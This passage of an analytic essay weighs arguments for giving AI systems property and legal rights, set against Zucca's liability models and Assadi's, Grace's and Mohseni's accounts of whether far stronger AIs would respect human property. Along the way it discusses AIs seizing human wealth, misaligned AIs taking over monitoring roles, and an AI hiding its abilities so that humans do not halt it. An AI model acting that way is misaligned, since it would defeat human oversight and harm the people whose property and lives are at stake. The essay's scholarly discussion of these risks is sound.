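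The argument also works only if AI rights permanently raise the growth rate. A one-time gain of 18 per cent, like the one from abolishing serfdom, would leave humans with 59 per cent of what they would otherwise have had, since they would get half of 118 instead of all of 100. A gain of that size benefits humans only if AIs take less than about 15 per cent of the total. Economists rightly counted the freed serfs' consumption as part of Russia's gain, because the serfs were among the people who benefited, but an argument based on *human* flourishing cannot count AIs' consumption in the same way.

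Salib and Goldstein therefore put great weight on innovation. In the economic models they cite, growth is modest if AI invents little and explosive if it keeps improving AI itself. They argue that owned AIs would have no reason to invent, and that owners often resist new technology, as American slaveholders resisted machines that would have replaced slaves. But a company that owns both an AI and its inventions has a strong reason to use it for research. The company might suppress an invention that threatened its own products, but it would risk a competitor developing the invention first.

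Most people may not get much of the gain through wages. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy in which computers can do all valuable work. Growth then comes from adding computing power, and a person's wage moves towards the value of the computing power needed to replace her. If computing time worth $10,000 can do a clerk's work for a year, no employer will pay her much more than that. Most of the new income goes to whoever owns the computers, and a right to property would let AIs buy them.

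When a reader on the forum LessWrong asked whether AIs with property rights would soon own everything, Salib and Goldstein replied that much depended on whether humans stayed relatively good at producing something. They also mentioned "cost disease", the tendency for spending to shift towards work that machines have not made cheaper. This would help human nurses and musicians, for example, as long as their customers insist on a human and have money to spend.

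To provide for everyone else, Salib and Goldstein rely on taxing large fortunes, whether humans or AIs hold them. A government could just as well tax the companies that own AIs today and share out the proceeds. A fair comparison would include taxes in both systems, but Salib and Goldstein's example leaves them out. High taxes on AIs would also weaken the incentive to work that the rights were supposed to create.

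### One owner, a hundred companies

The A-corp's owners would have limited liability when an AI does harm. In a paper summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank examines how this would affect safety. He first argues that AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can divide a business among many of them and put little money in each.

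Suppose a company runs 100 agents and the law requires it to hold $1,000 for each. Every year, each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an accident that costs somebody $100,000. Spending $20 a year on each agent would halve the risk and prevent $50 of harm on average, so it is worth doing.

| How the owner divides the agents | Money in each company | What the owner saves per agent by halving the risk |
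|---|---|---|
| One company of 100 | $100,000 | About $46 |
| Twenty companies of 5 | $5,000 | About $2.50 |
| A hundred companies of 1 | $1,000 | $0.50 |

The owner sets aside the same $100,000 in every case. With a single company, the victim of an accident can recover the full loss, and the owner gains by spending the $20. With a hundred companies, the victim gets $1,000 and the owner saves the $20. The owner keeps most of this protection even when each company has a few agents, as Zucca also finds.

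*How to Count AIs* predicts that owners won't split their businesses this way, because registering and funding each company costs money and many companies are awkward to run. It notes that the telephone company AT&T has not created millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. In the example, though, an owner who splits the business completely saves about $68 per agent each year in precautions and damages, so registration would have to cost more than that to deter him. AIs could also manage a hundred sets of accounts much more easily than AT&T's staff could. Courts can sometimes make owners pay if they underfunded a company, but only after the harm has happened and someone has traced the owner. Zucca would instead add together the liabilities of all the companies that one person controls.

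### One fault in every company

Zucca's second point is that many AI entities run on the same model, so one defect can cause harm through all of them at once. If 1,000 one-agent companies had accidents independently, about one company a year would cause $100,000 of harm, and an insurer could cover it by charging each company a little over $100. If the accidents all came from one shared defect, most years would have no accidents, but an occasional year would bring $100 million of harm, and the companies would have only $1 million between them to pay for it.

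Ordinary capital rules can fail to cover such a year. Regulators often require insurers to hold enough capital to survive with 99.5 per cent probability, or in all but the worst year in 200. A defect with a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing is rarer than that, so the rule may require no capital for it, and a developer that made it even rarer would get no credit. Zucca concludes that such a rule can provide almost no reward for preventing rare, shared failures.

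The developer is best placed to prevent the defect, but under current liability rules it bears only a small fraction of the harm. Zucca compares it to a bank that makes loans, bundles them and sells investors the right to the repayments. Regulators make such a bank keep at least 5 per cent of the risk, so that it has some reason to lend carefully. With AI, the victims are in the position of the investors, but they never chose the investment and cannot set a price for the risk.

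In the example, the companies cannot pay for $99 million of the harm. A developer that had to cover 5 per cent of this shortfall would owe $4.95 million. Halving the chance of the defect would prevent an average of $50,000 of harm a year but save the developer only about $2,500, so it would spend no more than $2,500 a year on doing so. Zucca finds that the developer takes efficient care only if it bears nearly all of the shortfall. If nobody can observe its safety work, it must bear the full harm that its defects cause. He would make developers liable for this harm and require them to hold enough capital to pay for it.

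Filan suggested to Salib a similar arrangement, in which each AI would have to buy liability insurance from its maker. Salib objected that a maker with no competitors could charge almost anything, because the AI could not be free without the policy. Letting other insurers compete would lower the price but give the maker less reason to build a safe AI.

Zucca's remedy makes AI rights harder to finance. In the example, full liability for the defect costs the developer an average of $100 a year per agent. If the developer owned the agents, it could pay this from everything they earned. If it received only a fifth of their revenue, each agent would have to earn $500 a year to cover the liability, before the developer recovered any training costs.

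## Whether much stronger machines would respect human property (2009–2026)

The case for trading with AI systems depends on humans having something to sell. If machines eventually do every job better and more cheaply, most people would have to live on land, shares and savings, and could do so only as long as the machines did not take them. The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2009 that law shared by humans and machines could protect this property. Later writers disagree about why the machines would keep such a law once they no longer needed humans.

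### Retiring among robots

Hanson compares living with robots to choosing a country. Someone looking for work wants a place where people value his skills, while a retiree cares more about low prices and safety from theft. Neither would choose mainly by reading surveys of the inhabitants' values. Once robots are vastly more capable than people, Hanson says, humans will be in the retiree's position. If the robots use the same law with humans as they use among themselves, even a modest income should buy a comfortable life in the rich economy the robots create.

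In his follow-up, *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson admits that workers who cannot compete may do badly. When cars replaced horses, most horses could not earn their keep. He answers that people can save, and that modest savings now could support many descendants if property stays secure. This does not help people who have no savings. Humanity would also have nowhere to go if the laws turned against it, whereas a retiree can move to another country.

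Katja Grace, an AI researcher who at first doubted Hanson's claim, worked out what might keep the law in force. In her account, law is a commitment by a very large group to side with anyone a stronger party tries to dominate. Robbing a minority therefore requires a coalition with most of the power, which is hard to assemble because anyone the plotters approach may report them. A successful robbery also makes the next one easier to organise, and some of the robbers may be the victims of that next robbery.

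Neither reason depends on kindness, so both could apply to robots. Grace accepted that compassion also restrains people, and suggested checking whether the law protects groups that few people would mind robbing, such as criminals and hated minorities. She suspected that it does to some extent, but had not studied the evidence closely.

Grace cares less about how far the robots surpass humans than about how many powerful robots there are. Three agents with half the world's power could conspire far more easily than millions could. She also fears any obvious dividing line between groups, because those on one side might see robbing everyone on the other as a special case that doesn't threaten them. She and Hanson therefore want humans and robots to live under the same laws. Legal duties that apply only to AI systems, such as Salib and Goldstein's ban on self-improvement, might make each system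 safer, but they would also create such a line.

### Who would be next?

Assadi makes the economic version of this argument. He asks why the other 49 American states do not seize the property of Alaska, which he values at roughly $1 trillion. They could make it legal by amending the constitution, and they would easily win a war. Americans do care about Alaskans, but Assadi thinks the main reason is that nobody else would then feel their own property was safe. People would work and invest less, so even the states that took the property would find less to buy.

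He expects AI systems to reason similarly about humans. Unlike Salib and Goldstein, he does not assume that these systems will want to buy human labour.

The risk needed to deter AIs from seizing human property depends on how much humans own. If humans owned 5 per cent of all wealth and AIs divided it among themselves in proportion to their existing wealth, each AI's wealth would grow by slightly more than 5 per cent. An AI that wants the highest expected wealth should refuse to take part if the seizure adds more than 5 percentage points to its own risk of later losing everything. If humans owned half of all wealth, the added risk would have to exceed 50 points. The argument therefore protects humans best when they own little, as Assadi expects they eventually will.

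In the AXRP podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Daniel Filan objects that the AIs could adopt a narrower rule that takes property only from those who produce nothing. Assadi replies that most AIs would expect newer models to make them obsolete one day, leaving them with savings and no work, like the humans. The most advanced AIs might not fear this, but they could still depend on weaker ones that would demand higher pay or stop working.

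Filan points out that the strongest AIs could take over the weaker ones' computers and run copies of themselves on them, which human conquerors cannot do. Assadi answers that computers are easier to wreck than land, so the weaker AIs could destroy what the attackers wanted. He adds that small models may remain the best choice for simple, repetitive jobs.

### Three ways the argument could fail

Assadi describes three arrangements that could replace the present system of property and leave humans out.

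One possibility is rule by a single AI that has outgrown the rest of the world and has no other AIs to contend with. This might happen if AI systems rapidly improved their own software in a feedback loop. In a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, the result depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles whenever total research effort doubles. Progress explodes if *r* is above 1 and fizzles out if it is below 1. Assadi thinks there is about an even chance that *r* has recently been above 1, but with the help of growing supplies of computers and data, which a sudden explosion would leave no time to expand. In January 2026 he put the chance of an explosion at 5 to 10 per cent. He admits that the data are very noisy. He expected AI to enter the economy gradually, partly because the best models still struggled with tasks like online shopping, but agents now shop for their users.

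AIs might also become so good at coordinating that they no longer need property. Assadi doubts that intelligence alone would achieve this. Even rational parties fail to reach agreements when they hide their strength or cannot bind their future selves. AIs could show one another their weights, but nobody can reliably read a network's intentions from them. They could jointly build a "treaty bot" to enforce a deal, but one party might hide a back door in it. Assadi also argues that a gap in ability need not lead to theft, since Amazon coordinates far better than a man selling ice cream on a beach and doesn't rob him. But Amazon and the ice-cream seller are both subject to a government stronger than either.

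The AIs might also agree that only AIs can own things. Assadi points out that most natural divisions between groups do not lead to war, and he expects many organisations to include both humans and AIs. He thinks that denying AIs rights would make the division between humans and AIs more dangerous. In 1804, after the slave revolt in Haiti, the country's ruler, Jean-Jacques Dessalines, ordered the killing of the French there.

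Filan replies that humans kill pigs without worrying that AIs might later treat humans the same way. Assadi answers that pigs do not respect anyone's rights, and that most people have never thought about future AIs, whereas AIs will know that more capable successors are coming. His answer may be right, but people have long reserved their strongest protections for their own species without feeling less safe.

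### What past seizures show

Assadi's main historical evidence is War Communism, under which the Bolsheviks nationalised Russian industry without compensation, requisitioned crops and suppressed private trade between 1918 and 1921. He says that industrial output fell by 80 per cent, the grain harvest by 40 per cent, and the population of Moscow and what is now St Petersburg by almost 60 per cent. War caused some of this damage. More importantly, the Bolsheviks took property from the people who grew the food and ran the factories, so their failure is good evidence against robbing producers but weak evidence about robbing people who produce nothing.

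Much of his evidence about conquest has the same limit, because the conquerors had a use for local rulers and taxpayers. He notes that some Indian royal houses kept their lands throughout British rule. He also tells a story in which the Mongols planned to kill the Chinese they had conquered and turn the country into pasture, until an adviser persuaded them to tax the people instead.

Assadi has a harder time explaining the treatment of Native Americans. Thomas Jefferson wanted them to take up modern farming, which would let them live on perhaps a tenth of their land while settlers took the rest. The Cherokees did, but Andrew Jackson's government broke its treaties and forced them west. Assadi argues that this was irrational as well as unjust, because other tribes learned not to trust the United States and fought harder. His argument would also predict that the removals made white settlers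 doubt their own titles, but they do not seem to have done so. He also told AXRP that Jefferson's plan was economically rational, though not necessarily just. An AI that followed a similar plan would leave humans alive but take most of what they owned.

Assadi considers Tasmania the most plausible case of a rational total seizure. Rising seas had cut the island off from Australia about 12,000 years earlier, and its small population had lost many technologies. In the early nineteenth century, European colonists killed many Tasmanians and moved most of the survivors to an island settlement, where nearly all of them died. Tasmanian women who had lived with seal hunters have living descendants. Assadi says that negotiation was impossible because the Tasmanians had no central authority, but George Augustus Robinson, a government agent, negotiated the surrender of most of the surviving groups in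 the early 1830s. The greater obstacle to a bargain was that the colonists had little reason to keep one.

Assadi's better point is that the two sides had never shared a system of property. If AIs develop within human institutions, removing humans would disrupt contracts and companies that the AIs also use. He guesses that the risk of human extinction or enslavement would be 5 to 10 per cent if AIs had property rights, and perhaps twice that if they did not.

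### AIs that police one another

In *Against Coercion*, published in November 2026, the philosopher Maria Sekatskaya proposes a "Synthetic Social Contract" that would make deleting a digital agent a crime. She expects several superintelligent systems to develop under different owners and governments. Each would want protection from the others as well as from humans, so if one tried to seize power, the rest would have an immediate reason to stop it. Unlike human police, they could act as fast as the attacker.

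This gives AIs a reason to defend one another, but it does not by itself explain why they would include humans in the pact. Sekatskaya answers that they would depend on human society for electricity, chips and legal institutions. She concedes that robots might eventually do all the physical work, but thinks a war would still be an unnecessary risk. An AI that could run its own power stations would face a smaller risk.

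The police also have to be trustworthy. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) models a population in which aligned AIs leave humans some resources and misaligned ones keep everything. Whichever kind keeps more grows faster. Suppose aligned AIs give up 10 per cent, and monitors catch half of the misaligned ones and take 40 per cent of their resources. The expected penalty is 20 per cent, so aligned AIs grow faster. But if the monitors come from the same population, the penalty shrinks as misaligned AIs spread among them. Once more than half of the population is misaligned, the expected penalty is below 10 per cent and the misaligned AIs take over.

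### What comparative advantage guarantees

Humans would be safer if their work were still useful to AIs. Economists often point out that two parties can gain from trade even when one is better at everything, because the gains depend on comparative advantage, which belongs to whoever gives up less to do a job.

Suppose a machine can write 100 reports or make 50 repairs in an hour, and Ben can write 1 report or make 2 repairs. In the time it takes to make one repair, the machine could write 2 reports, while Ben could write only half of one. If Ben spends an hour making 2 repairs and trades them for 2 reports, he gets twice as many reports as he could have written in that time. The AI that runs the machine gives Ben 2 reports for repairs that would have taken the machine as long as writing 4.

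The AI would never pay Ben more than 4 reports for an hour of repairs, because its machine could do the same repairs in the 144 seconds it takes to write 4 reports. Suppose the land and energy Ben needs for each hour he works could instead run the machine for 60 seconds. His wage can then cover his keep. If the machine becomes ten times faster at both jobs, Ben's repairs are still worth up to 4 reports, but the machine now writes those in about 14 seconds. His land and energy could still run it for 60 seconds, so an AI would outbid him for them. He still gains from trade, but he can no longer live on his wage. If he already owns the land, he can live on it or rent it out, as long as his title holds.

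The theorem also assumes that each side will leave the other alone if they do not trade. A comment in *Comparative advantage and AI*, an online discussion, points out that the theorem does not rule out one side doing better still by killing the other and taking its goods.

Salib and Goldstein nevertheless expect human labour to stay useful for longer than many people think. Humans may remain better at some valuable tasks after AIs surpass them at most others. Once AIs are better at those tasks too, their labour may be so valuable elsewhere that it still makes sense to leave some jobs to humans. That second reason depends on AI labour staying scarce. As a comment in *AI alignment through comparative advantage* puts it, an AI does not have a fixed size the way a person does. If it can add computers cheaply enough, it can do the humans' jobs without giving up more valuable work.

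### A bargain without leverage

Mohseni asks when a peaceful bargain would leave humans better off than they were before AI. The disagreement point, which is what each side gets without a deal, does not guarantee this. An AI could leave humans with less than they used to have by fighting them, or simply by outbidding them for land and energy, so humans might accept a bad deal to avoid something worse.

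In the model, humans receive a share *x* of all resources and the AI gets the rest. Human welfare is 1 − e^(−*sx*), where *s* is how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, humans had everything and *s* was 1. If AI raises *s* to 20, humans need only 5 per cent of the resources to be as well off as before.

An AI that does not care about humans will give them no more than their contribution is worth to it. If it could produce a fraction *θ* of its full output without them, it will give them at most 1 − *θ* of the resources. When *s* is 20, humans can be better off only if *θ* is below 0.95. Making the AI more capable does not change this limit, because its output with and without humans rises in the same proportion. But Mohseni assumes that more capable AIs will also depend less on humans, which raises *θ*. Once *θ* reaches 1, an AI has no reason to trade with humans.

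Humans could also threaten to do damage. If the AI would lose a fraction *γ* of its full output in a breakdown, the limit rises to 1 − *θ* + *γ*. A fully independent AI would then leave humans better off than before only if *γ* were above 5 per cent. Mohseni assumes that *γ* will shrink, because the AI's output will grow faster than the damage humans can do.

Assadi could reasonably dispute this assumption. If seizing human property made AIs afraid to invest, the loss would grow with their economy, so *γ* could stay high. This part of Mohseni's model leaves out that fear because it treats all AIs as one party, so no AI in it can worry that its own property will be seized next. But Mohseni accepts that institutions could protect humans for as long as they keep conflict costly.

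Without such leverage, the AI would have to care about humans. Let *α* be the weight it gives human welfare, from 0 to 1, and *κ* the amount of its own goal it achieves per unit of resources. If the AI is fully independent and has all the bargaining power, *α* must be greater than *κ*/(*κ* + *s*/e). When *s* is 20, this threshold is about 0.58 for a *κ* of 10, 0.93 for 100 and 0.99 for 1,000. The threshold approaches 1 only if the AI's use for resources grows much faster than the productivity of resources in human hands. If *s* also rises tenfold as *κ* goes from 100 to 1,000, the threshold stays at 0.93. Mohseni acknowledges that the premise could be false.

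Mohseni doubts that contract rights would replace this care. In Salib and Goldstein's model, peace requires future trade to be worth more than the 5,000 points gained from a one-sided attack, and an AI that needs nothing from humans gains nothing from trading with them. It would want new terms, as Buchanan expected of people whose relative strength had grown. Any law that still bound it would need an enforcer, and if the enforcer were another AI, humans would depend on whether that AI cared about them.

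Humans might foresee this and halt AI development, even when both sides would gain from continuing. A binding promise by the AI could prevent that loss, and Mohseni thinks people should secure one while they can still stop. They may not know how long they have, because an AI that expects humans to halt it once it looks powerful has a reason to hide its abilities.

An AI's dependence on humans would not help all humans equally. If several groups can supply what the AI needs, they will undercut one another until none does better than it would have without a deal. A small group that controlled the supply of chips might therefore prosper long after most people had lost their bargaining power.

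### Equality with human-like machines

Arvan (2022), in *Varieties of Artificial Moral Agency and the New Control Problem*, considers machines with a moral psychology like ours. They would understand fairness but also be selfish and open to temptation, and he thinks they would probably be persons with rights. His "new control problem" is how to stop humans and these machines from dominating each other.

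Arvan follows Hume and Rawls in holding that justice is realistic only between parties with roughly similar powers and needs. He argues that human dictators fall because none of them is vastly superior to everyone else, but a machine might be. It could think much faster than people, predict and manipulate them, and move around the world electronically. If people built in a kill switch to protect themselves, they would probably abuse that power.

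He finds problems with every remedy he considers. Limiting the machines' intelligence may wrong them, and enhancing humans could start an arms race. Implants that made both sides behave fairly would restrict their freedom, and mass surveillance may be unjust to both humans and machines.

Grace's account gives a partial answer. A frail old woman can keep her house although any burglar could overpower her, because other people will take her side. Rough equality among the enforcers may therefore be enough to protect weaker owners. But human property would then be safe only while enough powerful machines chose to defend it, so humans would hold it by permission, as Hume's weak creatures held their possessions.

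### Taking property lawfully

A much stronger group could take human property legally by changing the law. Critics of Assadi's argument have suggested that AIs could vote for taxes on land or wealth that humans without jobs could not afford.

Suppose Clara has 1,000 in savings that earn 5 per cent a year, and she needs 10 a year to live on. A yearly tax of 7 per cent on all wealth would use up her savings in about 54 years. An AI with the same savings would owe the same tax but could pay it from its wages. The tax breaks no contract and does not single out humans, so the AIs that still work might not see it as a threat to themselves.

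Young people could pass a similar law against the retired but don't, partly because they love their parents and expect to retire themselves. AIs might not love humans, but if Assadi is right that they expect to become obsolete, they would have a similar reason to keep such taxes low. An AI that believed its maker would keep upgrading it would not have that reason.

Another critic has argued that owning shares in AI companies may protect people less than it seems to. A shareholder is entitled to part of the profits but does not get to decide what the AI values. If a few executives or officials set the AI's goals during a period of rapid change, they could decide whether it honoured her claim.

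A constitution could limit taxes on savings or guarantee everyone enough land to live on. But whoever had the power to amend it could remove either protection, as the 49 states could in Assadi's example.
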